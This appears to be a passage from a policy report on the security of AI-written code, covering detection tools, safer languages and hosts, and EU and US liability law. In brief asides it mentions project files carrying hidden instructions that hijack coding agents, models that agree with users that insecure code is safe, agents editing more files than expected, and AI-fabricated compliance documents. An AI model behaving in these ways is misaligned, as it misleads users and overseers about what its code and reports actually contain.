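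Companies' own figures leave it unclear how well these tools work. OpenAI reports that Codex Security's false-positive rate fell by more than 50% during testing, which could mean a fall from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%. Anthropic has a plugin that makes Claude review its changes as it works. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the plugin reduced security comments on pull requests by 30–40% in internal tests. This suggests that fewer flaws reached the pull requests, although the figure counts only those that later reviewers noticed. Justin Cappos, who helped develop the format of a US government contest for AI security tools, says in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools beat expectations but that many AI bug reports are "junk".

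Once a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed correctly. In *SecProbe* (2026), coding agents had to identify and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks, and the best combination of model and agent program fully succeeded in 28% of its runs. Many of the other runs made partial progress. This is one reason the makers of these products leave the final decision on a fix to a person.

### Languages, libraries and templates

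Some flaws can't occur if the program is written in a suitable language. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust normally prevent a program from writing past the end of its reserved space, either by stopping the program first or by not letting it compile. About two thirds of the errors that Tihanyi and colleagues found in AI-written C programs were memory mistakes, so a tool that chose a memory-safe language when the user had no preference would avoid most of them without a scanner. An attacker might still be able to crash the program, and choosing another language is of little use to someone extending an existing C project.

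Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors. One flaw in Yang and colleagues' collection was in Wasmtime, a program written mainly in Rust that runs untrusted code in isolation. After a change, Wasmtime expected table numbers from one list, but part of the program still supplied numbers from another. Wasmtime could then use the wrong table, even though both kinds of number were valid in Rust.

Libraries can also remove a danger by default. Python's ordinary XML tools accept small files whose instructions can make them expand until they exhaust the computer's memory. A replacement library, defusedxml, rejects such files and otherwise works almost identically. When Lunghi and colleagues had Semgrep recommend it, DeepSeek produced a working and secure program in 30 of 99 cases and broke 2 programs. This was the only rule that did more good than harm for at least two of their three models, probably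 because the fix is a simple substitution. If the standard library rejected these files by default, models wouldn't need the recommendation.

Updates to a programming language can protect code that a model has already written. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven AI-written programs and succeeded with six. The seventh unpacked archives without checking where the files would go, but Python 3.12 raised an error when the attack tried to write a file outside the intended folder. The program would still be vulnerable on a version of Python without that protection.

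Templates apply the same idea to whole applications. Koul and colleagues recommend that companies give vibe coders a starting project in which logins, private file storage and key handling already work safely. The model then has to write less of the risky code and has safe code to imitate. Their marketing platform reached 150 users with this kind of support, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many flaws the support prevented.

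### The case for guarantees

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits argues that using AI to check AI is the wrong approach for the most dangerous flaws. These often depend on a rare combination of conditions, such as an unusual input that arrives while the program is handling an error. A large program has far too many combinations for a defender to try them all, so checks often miss a flaw because they never reach the conditions that trigger it. An attacker can concentrate on one program for as long as it takes. Next year's models may also find flaws that today's reviewers miss.

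Livshits would instead prevent the model from producing certain flaws. A model normally writes one token at a time, and constrained decoding rules out any token that would break a fixed rule. This is difficult for security because an unfinished program can look unsafe when it isn't. For example, the code may read a visitor's message and not clean it until three lines later. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it, so that a rule can apply to all of it at once. Most security fixes are one or two lines long, and a rule could insert them wherever they are missing, for example by adding a length check before the program reads from a list.

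The argument is strong for flaws that a rule can describe, and memory-safe languages already show that such guarantees can work. But Livshits presents no test of the proposal, and an inflexible rule can be wrong in some contexts. The models that followed Semgrep's advice on BaxBench made their applications unreachable, and a hard rule would have caused the same failure every time.

Authorisation is a bigger difficulty. In a clinic's booking system, patients should see only their own appointments, while the receptionist needs to see everyone's. A rule could force the program to check permissions before every database query, but someone still has to specify what the permissions should be. Livshits describes a system called Astrogator, which turns a request into a precise description for the user to confirm and then checks the code against it. In a test, it verified 83% of the correct programs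 and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. Livshits doubts that this suits vibe coding, because people who accept every change without reading it would probably accept a wrong description too.

AI reviewers can at least guess from the rest of the project what the permissions should be, but they too are weaker at finding these errors. The models Yang and colleagues tested found nearly three quarters of the memory flaws on average, but only about half of the logic errors.

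### Limits set by the host

CSIS points out that many break-ins result from how a company set up its systems, which reviewing the source code can't reveal. A hosting platform can inspect those settings and refuse to put a dangerous program online.

Lovable, which both builds and hosts applications, scans each one for 10 to 15 seconds before publication. Among other things, it checks for missing row-level security policies. These database rules determine which records each user can read or change, and protect the data even when the application's code doesn't check permissions. Lovable can fix some problems automatically if the fix won't affect how the application works.

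A quick scan can easily detect a missing policy, but checking whether an existing policy is right is harder. A policy that lets any logged-in user read every record might be fine for a public forum but disastrous for the clinic. Researchers could measure how much Lovable's scan helps by using Deng and colleagues' method to audit applications published before and after it was introduced.

Restricting permissions reduces the damage when a flaw gets through. In the Thoughtworks project that Koul and colleagues describe, one of the program's accounts could create access tokens for databases and other systems it didn't need. An attacker who took over that account could have moved through much of the company's cloud workspace. The team noticed the problem before running the code. If the host granted only access that had been requested and justified, security would depend less on someone noticing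 such mistakes.

GitHub also restricts its Copilot agent. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can add code to only one branch (a separate copy of the project) and can't approve or merge its own work. A person has to do that, and if the project requires approvals, it can't be the person who gave the agent the task. Replit, another platform that builds and hosts applications, says its firewall blocks known malicious packages before they download.

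### Which checks run by default

The table compares checks in several leading tools, based on their makers' documentation.

| Check | On by default? | Cost and control |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: scans and AI review of Copilot's agent | Yes | No extra security licence; administrators can disable individual tools |
| Lovable: scan before publication | Yes | Runs automatically when the user publishes |
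| Lovable: ban on publishing with critical findings | Only in new Enterprise workspaces | Administrators can enable it elsewhere |
| Replit: scans during building and before publication | Yes | A setting determines whether critical findings block publication |
| Anthropic: Claude Code reviews its changes as it works | No | Users install a plugin, which then runs automatically |
| Anthropic: security review command in Claude Code | No | Users run it when they want a review |
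| Anthropic: Claude Security | No | Enterprise plan; administrators must enable it |
| OpenAI: Codex Security | No | Four paid plans; charges by use after the customer opts in |

Most of the checks that run by default are quick scans, while users generally have to install, enable or pay for the AI reviewers that look for harder flaws. GitHub is an exception because it includes an AI review. Cost is an obvious reason. Reviews by Opus 5.5 averaged $0.44 each in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, so checking 20 changes a day at that price would cost almost $9. Anthropic also offers a plugin version of Claude Security outside the Enterprise plan, but its scans count towards the user's usage allowance.

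Developers sometimes have good reasons to switch a check off. GitHub mentions projects where CodeQL takes a long time, and a false alarm that blocks publication could stop a business from fixing an urgent fault. But someone who doesn't know what CodeQL does can't make that decision well, and is unlikely to install a security plugin. Lovable's ban on publishing with critical findings is on by default only for new Enterprise customers, who are more likely than a lone vibe coder to have security staff.

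Which checks apply also depends on where the code goes. A person who copies a function from a chat window into a website and uploads it to an ordinary web host bypasses every check in the table. Their only protections are the safeguards the model includes unprompted and whatever the language, libraries and host provide.

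## What does the law already require, and of whom?

EU law makes the company that sells a program responsible for its security, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Most of these requirements start in December 2027. A separate EU law lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm from defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Makers of AI coding tools will often have to secure their own products, but neither law clearly holds them responsible for the code those tools write. The United States has no general law on product security and relies on lawsuits, consumer protection and contracts.

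### The company that sells the program

Suppose a small company sells a photo organiser that customers install on their home computers. One of its developers asks a coding agent for a function that unpacks downloaded albums. The function works, but it doesn't check where the unpacked files go, a mistake that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in AI-written Python. A customer opens an album from a stranger, and the unpacked files overwrite years of family photos.

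The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. It puts most duties on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The photo company is therefore the manufacturer, and would be even if a freelancer had written the program or nobody at the company had read the function.

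The act has no exception for AI-written code. Its requirements, described in the preamble as "technology-neutral", apply to the finished product and to how the manufacturer maintains it. This makes practical sense. An unpacking function without the check may be harmless in a program that opens only the manufacturer's own files but dangerous in one that opens files from strangers. The manufacturer knows which kind of program it sells and can send customers an update when someone finds a flaw. The tool maker may not know where the function ended up or who uses it.

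Annex I of the act requires products to have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", according to the wording on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. The second requirement is fairly narrow. Programmers have known about this type of unpacking flaw for years, but nobody knows this program has it until someone looks. If the coding agent had instead added an old library with a published CVE, the company would have shipped a known vulnerability. A newly written flaw is more likely to breach the first requirement, because a sensible assessment of a program that opens strangers' files would have covered this attack.

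Annex I also requires a secure default configuration, except where a business customer agrees otherwise for a made-to-order product. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of a product that can use both a secure network protocol and an older, weaker one. The manufacturer should turn on the secure protocol by default and allow the other only where older equipment needs it. This is "secure by default" in the older sense, so it applies to how the photo organiser is set up when the customer installs it and does not directly affect what a coding agent writes.

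The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the product's intended and foreseeable use, write the assessment down and keep it up to date. It can't leave a serious risk in place because its budget is tight. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's reading of the Commission's final guidance, gives the example of a control system, where the warning "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace a login. By the same reasoning, the photo company couldn't make up for the missing check by telling customers to open albums only from people they trust.

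Manufacturers must also take care when they include other people's components. Coding agents often add libraries that nobody asked for, and *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, concludes that a company is unlikely to comply if nobody checks those libraries or records their use. Sometimes the library doesn't exist. Models tend to invent the same plausible package names repeatedly, so an attacker can publish malware under one of them and wait for a coding agent to install it. The act requires manufacturers to keep a list of components, which makes such a package easier to find, but someone still has to recognise it as malicious.

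Bristows says the act doesn't outlaw vibe coding. A company can use as much AI-written code as it likes if the product meets the act's requirements. The firm doubts that unreviewed code will meet them, and warns that hastily written prototypes tend to end up in finished products.

### Self-assessment, deadlines and reports

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. They prepare technical documentation, sign a declaration that the product complies and put the CE mark on it. The act requires a stricter procedure for certain products, including smart door locks, alarm systems and baby monitors, but a photo organiser would almost certainly qualify for self-assessment. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and fines for breaching the security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

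Technical standards should eventually make it clearer what companies must do to comply. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially listed, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. None had been listed by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Under a draft timetable described in cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the two core standards, on secure development and on handling vulnerabilities, were due by 31 October 2026. Some others were not due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers have to comply.

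The EU Cyber Resilience Act is still due to apply in full from 11 December 2027. The Commission's final guidance, which isn't legally binding, left that date unchanged in July 2026, and Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, also gives December 2027.

Software first sold before that date is mostly exempt from the security requirements unless someone later makes a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it affects the product's compliance or its intended purpose, largely regardless of how much code it involves. If the photo company added the album feature to an older program in 2028, that could count, because the feature gives attackers a new way in. Even then, the company would not have to bring the whole older program into compliance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Coding agents make substantial modifications harder to track. Bristows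 mentions complaints that agents edit more files than users expect, and a company that doesn't read the changes can't tell whether any of them requires a new assessment.

The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before they began. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency about severe security incidents and about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

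The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. SCHUTZWERK notes that a published method of attack isn't enough without evidence that someone has used it. In the example, the photo company would have 24 hours after tracing the lost photos to the malicious album. A company whose staff can't read its code may take a long time to reach that point. Because the duty applies only once an attack has happened, it helps warn other people but can't protect the first victim.

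### Programs the act does not cover

Many vibe-coded programs fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they run on a server. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser generally isn't. The exception is a web application that supports a product, such as the online service behind a smart thermostat.

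The vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues audited were all web applications, so the act would probably not apply to most of them. Another EU law, the NIS 2 directive, sets security duties for cloud services, but generally only for companies that are at least medium-sized. A lone vibe coder with a booking website is too small, but still has to protect customers' personal data under EU data protection law, which applies to businesses of any size.

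The act also doesn't cover programs that a company writes and runs only for itself, or open-source software that its developers don't make money from. But a free app can still count as a commercial product, and so be covered, if users have to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising.

As an employee, the developer who accepted the unpacking function has no separate duty under the act. Someone who vibe-codes an installable app alone and sells it is a manufacturer, with much the same duties as a software company. A freelancer could be one too. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company that licenses source code to another business is responsible for the code as supplied, but not for the buyer's later changes. Lewis Silkin confirms that the final guidance still covers commercially licensed source code.

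### Is a code generator a covered product?

A coding agent is software, so the act can also apply to its maker. As with any other program, it matters where the software runs. A model on the maker's servers counts as part of an installed product if it meets three conditions: it processes data at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development. Applying these conditions to common kinds of code generator gives roughly these results:

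| Tool | Is the tool a covered product? | Is the model part of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat website that people use in a browser | Generally not | Generally not |
| Installed coding agent with its maker's own model | Yes | Probably |
| Installed editor extension with another company's model | Yes | Probably not, but the extension's maker has to assess the risks of relying on it |

The act would therefore cover an installed agent but not a browser tool, even if both used the same model to write the same function.

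For a covered tool, the requirements concern the tool's own security. The maker of a coding agent would have to address the risk that a hidden instruction in a project file hijacks the agent, or that the agent leaks the user's passwords. The act defines a vulnerability as a flaw "of a product with digital elements". The missing check in the photo organiser is therefore a flaw in the photo company's product, even if the agent that wrote the code is itself secure.

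One argument that the act goes further relies on the risk assessment, which must cover reasonably foreseeable use. A tool maker can easily foresee that some customers will sell generated code they have never read, so its assessment arguably should include the risk to the people who buy that code. The act doesn't rule this out, but its list of requirements sets no standard for the code a product writes.

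The other argument relies on the Commission's statement that source code is on the market once a manufacturer provides it to customers commercially. Tool makers provide source code to paying customers, so the statement, read literally, could make every generated function a product of the tool maker, with its own risk assessment, declaration and support period. That would be unworkable for a 20-line function whose purpose only the user knows. Tool makers also fit the definition of a manufacturer badly, because they don't normally market their customers' code under their own name. The draft guidance excludes unfinished code shared during development, which describes much of what a coding agent produces. These points make the argument weak, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

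If generated code belongs to the company that ships it, tool makers may not find out which mistakes their products repeat. A manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability in a component has to tell whoever makes or maintains it, but for a generated function there may be nobody to tell. A thousand companies could each fix the same unpacking flaw without the coding agent's maker learning about it.

### What the AI Act adds

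The EU's AI Act adds little on the security of generated code. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and products also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the security requirement by complying with that law. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring, doesn't include writing ordinary software. Nor does the photo organiser count as an AI system just because an AI system wrote part of it.

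Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also protect the models themselves from attack, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Someone could argue that a model which repeats one flaw across thousands of programs creates such a risk. That would be a new use of a broad phrase, and it would still not settle how secure the code has to be.

The AI Act also requires some AI-generated content to carry a mark that software can detect. For AI systems already on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December, according to the European Commission (2026). A mark would not make code safer, but if the duty extends to program code, it might help researchers identify AI-written code. They currently rely on tags that users can delete.

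Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify it and reduce overlaps with other laws. The Commission may publish guidance on how the AI Act fits with the Cyber Resilience Act, and that guidance would be a natural place to address code generators.

### Can a company fake compliance?

In *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, the legal researcher Kemper doubts that the Cyber Resilience Act will do much to prevent insecure AI-written software. A company could ask a coding agent to write the program, then a risk assessment, then documents explaining how the program meets every requirement. The act doesn't require a person to do any of this thinking. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance, so no outsider needs to see the documents before the product goes on sale. For riskier products that need an outside assessor, Kemper questions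 whether the assessor would notice that an AI had made up the paperwork.

Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, calls this "vibe compliance". The photo company's documents might describe a check on every unpacked file, in convincing detail, even though the program has no such check. Kemper expects such discrepancies to be discovered mostly after an attack, which would leave liability for damages as the main remedy.

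Kemper is right that the act relies heavily on companies checking themselves, but it also requires manufacturers to test their products regularly and effectively. A company that generated a test report without doing the tests has broken the law. If an authority investigates or a customer sues, a written claim about a check that doesn't exist would be damaging evidence. An investigator could expose this lie in minutes by opening a malicious album. But authorities can investigate only a small share of the programs on sale, and they have no obvious reason to start with a little-known photo organiser.

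Kemper's view that only manual review can make software secure has held up less well. Kemper wrote in 2025 that prompting can't find vulnerabilities in code, but Yang and colleagues have since shown that leading models can find most of the vulnerabilities in a set of real code changes. An AI-written risk assessment can therefore be based on a serious search for flaws. Kemper also accepts that such assessments could help small companies without security staff, if someone reads them and acts on the advice. A false assessment is a problem whoever wrote it, but AI has made plausible false ones much easier to produce.

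### Compensation for the person harmed

A fine doesn't compensate the customer who lost the photos. Compensation comes under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to put into national law and which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive names software as a product, and its preamble includes software used over the internet, so it covers web applications that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

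Liability under the directive is strict. The customer doesn't have to prove that the photo company was careless, only that the program was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take security requirements into account. The company can't reduce its liability to the customer by pointing out that a criminal made the album, and it can't use its licence terms to exclude liability.

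The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The album destroys a customer's family photos | Yes |
| The album destroys a photographer's work for clients | No, because the data was for professional use |
| An attacker copies private photos and publishes them | Not for the loss of privacy alone, but yes for any medically recognised psychological harm |
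| An attacker takes over a heating controller and starts a fire in a home | Yes, for injuries and for damage to private property |
| A forged log entry makes a shop send out goods nobody paid for | No, because the shop is a business and its loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore does not cover many common consequences of insecure software, including stolen business data and most fraud against companies. Victims of a data leak may have a claim under data protection law instead. Even the customer with the family photos might receive little. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss, and compensation for distress over irreplaceable pictures depends on national law.

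Proving that a program is defective can be difficult for someone who has never seen its code. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Breaches of the Cyber Resilience Act could often qualify, but its security requirements don't apply until December 2027. For about a year before then, customers will have the new right to compensation but won't be able to use breaches of those requirements to help prove their case.

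### Could the customer claim from the tool maker?

The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. The customer could try to argue that the unpacking function was a component and that the tool maker was its manufacturer.

This argument conflicts with the directive's preamble, which treats the "mere source code of software" as information rather than a product. In a footnote to its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission concludes that companies can't be liable under the directive for computer code they put on the market, although national negligence laws may still apply. That conclusion is too broad if it means all code, since the directive expressly covers software, which consists of code. It makes more sense for source code that nobody has yet turned into a working program, which is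 what a code generator usually delivers.

But the directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that becomes part of a product. A court could decide that the function became a component when the photo company built it into the program. The tool maker would then have another defence, because component makers aren't liable when the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The tool maker could argue that it supplied what the developer asked for, a function that unpacks albums.

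The customer could also argue that the coding agent itself was a defective product. The directive covers software wherever it runs, so a claim could be brought even over a chat website. The customer would have to show that people are entitled to expect safe code from such a tool without asking for it. Evidence that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the flaw could help. The tool maker would reply that it warned users to review the code, and that the photo company chose to sell it anyway. Courts have not yet had a chance to rule on this under the new directive.

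It is simpler for the customer to claim from the photo company, because none of these complications arise there. The company could then try to recover the money from the tool maker, but their contract may prevent that. The ban on excluding liability protects injured people but doesn't stop two businesses from agreeing how to divide the cost. If the seller is a lone vibe coder with no money or insurance, the customer may win the case and still receive nothing.

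### The United States

According to Kemper, the United States has no general product security law like the Cyber Resilience Act, only rules for particular sectors and the possibility of lawsuits. The photo company could sell its program there without a risk assessment or a declaration. Federal guidance on secure software development is voluntary for ordinary commercial software.

A customer could sue for negligence, but would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. Negligence claims over insecure software are difficult because many states don't allow them for purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a "product" under state strict liability rules, which developed around physical goods.

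Contract terms make a claim harder still. American law generally lets a seller offer software "as is", without the usual implied promise that it is fit for use, and cap any damages. Kemper notes that software companies often limit their liability this way. The tool maker can use such terms against the photo company, and the photo company can use them against its customers. A business that commissions software can negotiate for security requirements in the contract, but someone buying a photo organiser has to accept the standard terms.

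The Federal Trade Commission can take action against unfair or deceptive business practices without relying on a customer's contract. In 2017 it sued D-Link over security flaws in routers and internet cameras that the company had advertised as secure. A judge dismissed a claim of unfair practices because the agency had not identified consumers who had suffered actual harm. D-Link settled the rest of the case in 2019 by agreeing to run a software security programme with outside assessments. The agency might bring a similar case against a tool maker that falsely advertised its code as secure, but it would have much less basis for a case against one that promised nothing about security.

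The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow federal lawsuits over defective design. It covers AI systems in general and sets no security standard for the code they write, so a court would still have to decide whether leaving out the check on unpacked files was a defect in the coding agent.

Kemper considers whether the market could solve the problem without new laws, through customers avoiding insecure software. But customers can't see how secure a program is, and many care more about price and features, so a company that pays for careful review may lose sales to one that doesn't. Someone buying a photo organiser can compare how well two programs sort pictures, but can't easily tell which one checks where it puts the files from a stranger's album.

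## Should makers of code generators be required to make them safer, and how would a rule work?

When customers can't see how secure a program is, competition gives its seller little reason to pay for security. The same is true of companies that make code generators. Public bodies and researchers have called for these tools to write safer code, but mostly as good practice rather than as a legal requirement. The case for a legal duty is strongest where a simple fix suits nearly every program, as with forged log entries, and much weaker where the right code depends on facts only the user knows. A rule also needs a test that a tool maker can pass only by making its tool safer. A minimum benchmark score, the obvious candidate, is easy to reach without doing that.

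### Calls for good practice and calls for law

Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told a security conference in March 2026 that AI coding tools must be "designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*. His colleague Dave Chismon published a list of safeguards the same day. It starts with models that write secure code by default, and adds AI code review, fixed rules that limit what a program can do, and hosting platforms that contain bad code.

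Horne was urging an industry to act when he said "must", and he didn't propose a law. Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* presents the safeguards as measures security leaders should advocate. The NCSC calls vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present. It also admits that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", in a passage that appears in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*. This uncertainty is a good reason not to write Chismon's whole list into law yet, though some items are much better understood than others.

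CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the burden of securing AI-written code "should not rest solely on individual users", and that AI developers, organisations that produce code at scale, and policymakers should share it. CSET also suggests that developers might neglect security if left alone, because the usual benchmarks score code on whether it works and not on whether it is safe. In its key findings, CSET favours existing guidance on secure development and would extend secure-by-design principles to code generators. The findings don't include a legal duty or specify who pays when something goes wrong.

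The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security leaves validation to the user. Its guidance is written for organisations, which can assign someone to do this, but the approach could work badly for a person alone. The Centre itself warns that AI models tend to agree with their users. Someone who asks "This login page is secure, isn't it?" may well get a yes. The Centre advises asking neutral questions and not treating the tool's agreement as proof, but a vibe coder who can't read code has few other ways to check.

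The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more open to legislation, but its recent proposals don't address flaws in the code that customers ask for. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that AI companies could have prevented recent breaches of other people's websites by taking basic precautions when they tested their models. In June, Guariglia (2026) told Congress on the EFF's behalf that it should provide "necessary and balanced regulations" for AI in general. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) says that any rules on AI and cybersecurity should follow established best practice. If lawmakers applied that principle to code generators, they would start from known secure coding practices instead of inventing new ones for AI.

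Tool makers have mostly directed their calls for better security at their customers. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter whose supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Lovable and Replit, urges every organisation to "raise the security bar" for what it buys, builds and deploys, including AI-generated code. This applies to tool makers only as it does to every other organisation. The letter's separate list for frontier AI companies covers funding, training, access to models and security tools, but not safer generated code. Veracode sells independent checks on generated code, and its *OpenAI’s Cyber Threat Warning* interprets the letter as support for them.

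In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposed that governments require model developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to "secure the systems they control". The tool maker controls the code generator, but the company that ships a program controls that program. The most natural reading is therefore that the company would be responsible for generated code in the program, as it already is under EU law. The US government has relied on voluntary measures. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

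The open-source group OpenSSF has published security instructions that developers can give their coding agents, but these are also only advice. Volunteers who give software away have their own reason to fear new duties, since they have no sales revenue to pay damages with.

### Why put the duty on the tool maker?

The maker of a code generator could change an unsafe default once, instead of leaving each user to check for the flaw. If 100,000 people asked for a logging function and each spent ten minutes learning about log injection and checking the answer, that would take nearly 17,000 hours in total. A few companies supply the models behind most popular tools, so a rule that changed those companies' behaviour would affect a great many programs.

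A fix made by the tool maker can also spread a mistake to all its users at once. This might have happened if a tool maker had built in the scanner advice that made web applications unreachable. But a tool maker, unlike an individual user, can test a change on thousands of projects before releasing it.

Tool makers also have models that are good at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at this task. Yet GPT-5.5 wrote insecure code in about a third of Veracode's tasks. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Such searches can use far more computing time than an ordinary answer, though.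 These results show that tool makers could check much more of the code their products write, but not that they could check all of it at a price users would accept.

The second argument is that novices can't judge code. According to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*, people with little technical experience often produce code that is unreliable or has critical problems. Some will hire a reviewer before putting a program online, but many choose vibe coding because they don't want to hire anyone.

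Professionals can't be relied on to keep vulnerable code out of use either. In a Checkmarx survey reported by SC Magazine UK, 75% of firms admitted to frequently or sometimes deploying code they knew was vulnerable, though Checkmarx sells security products and "sometimes" could mean once a year. The survey supports requiring safer tools, because better warnings would not have helped firms that already knew about the flaws, whereas a tool that wrote safer code would have left them fewer flaws to ignore. But it also supports the other side, because a firm that knowingly ships a vulnerable program has made its own choice, and it's hard to see why the tool maker should pay for that.

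Courts have begun to reject the defence that users can check AI output. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, although Google had argued that people know not to trust them blindly. In a Canadian case two years earlier, Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised. Schneier, a security expert who supports liability, concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

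This may not help the case against tool makers. Google wrote and published its summaries itself, and Air Canada ran the chatbot on its own website. When a photo company's developer uses a coding agent, the photo company is arguably deploying it. Under Schneier's principle, the photo company would then answer for the agent's mistakes, just as it would for an employee's.

The last argument is that buyers can't tell how secure the generated code will be. Large companies can partly solve this by reading published test results, and Veracode advises them to consider security when they choose a model. But many of the people at risk don't choose the tool, such as patients whose medical records leak from a clinic's vibe-coded booking system. Better-informed buyers would protect those patients only if the buyers cared enough about other people's data.

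### Objections to a duty

A tool maker doesn't know where the code will run, which is a serious objection to a rule that all generated code must be secure. The objection is much weaker against a rule about log messages or database queries, where the safe version takes one line and suits almost everyone. For code whose safety depends on where it runs, a rule could require the tool to ask the user about the setting, or to assume the riskiest one, which might make the code reject input that users need.

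Users can also override a default. A duty that covers only what the tool does before anyone overrides it mostly solves this problem. If a user asks for the unsafe version after a clear explanation, the tool maker has met its duty. But it is hard to decide what counts as a clear explanation. A tool maker could protect itself by showing a warning on every request, and users would soon dismiss the warnings without reading them. A regulator would therefore have to check how often users see a warning as well as whether it exists.

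Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download one, retrain it and run it without the developer's knowledge. A rule could still cover companies that sell products built on these models or host them for customers. People without expensive hardware use the models this way, but the rule would miss individuals who run one themselves. The CWEval results don't suggest that open-weight models produce much less secure code than other models, which makes this gap less of a concern.

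Compliance would cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Running a benchmark is fairly cheap, and the security training behind *SecPI* cost less than $100, but legal advice, documentation and repeated testing could cost far more. A start-up that builds on another company's model can't retrain it, so a rule should require only what the start-up controls, such as the hidden instructions it gives the model and its checks on output. Doing nothing also favours large firms, though among the users of these tools rather than their makers. CSET expects larger organisations to cope better with insecure AI-written code because they have the money and staff to check it.

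A duty on tool makers might also make everyone else less careful. The photo company could skip its review because the coding agent came with a certificate. The simplest way to avoid this is to leave the photo company fully responsible to its customers and let it recover part of the cost from the tool maker. Schneier argues in *On Software Liabilities* that courts already divide blame in complicated cases, such as car accidents involving several drivers, bad weather and a badly designed road. He adds that we still hold restaurants responsible for the food they serve, even though none can remove every risk of food poisoning.

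### How buggy is too buggy?

Quintin and McKinney (2026), in *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, repeat the common view among experts that any software people use has a vulnerability somewhere. Every tool maker would therefore break a law that demanded perfect code. Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* summarises the lawyer Jim Dempsey's proposal for setting a legal standard for software in general.

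Dempsey considers warranty, negligence, product liability and certification as possible foundations for a law. He finds that all four lead to the same question: "How buggy is too buggy?" Existing frameworks for secure development don't answer it, because they describe how a company should work, not how safe its software should be. Dempsey would therefore draw up a list of flaws that no software should contain, using sources such as MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and hold vendors liable for those. For less obvious flaws, a vendor could avoid or limit liability by showing that it had followed good development practices, a legal protection called a safe harbour.

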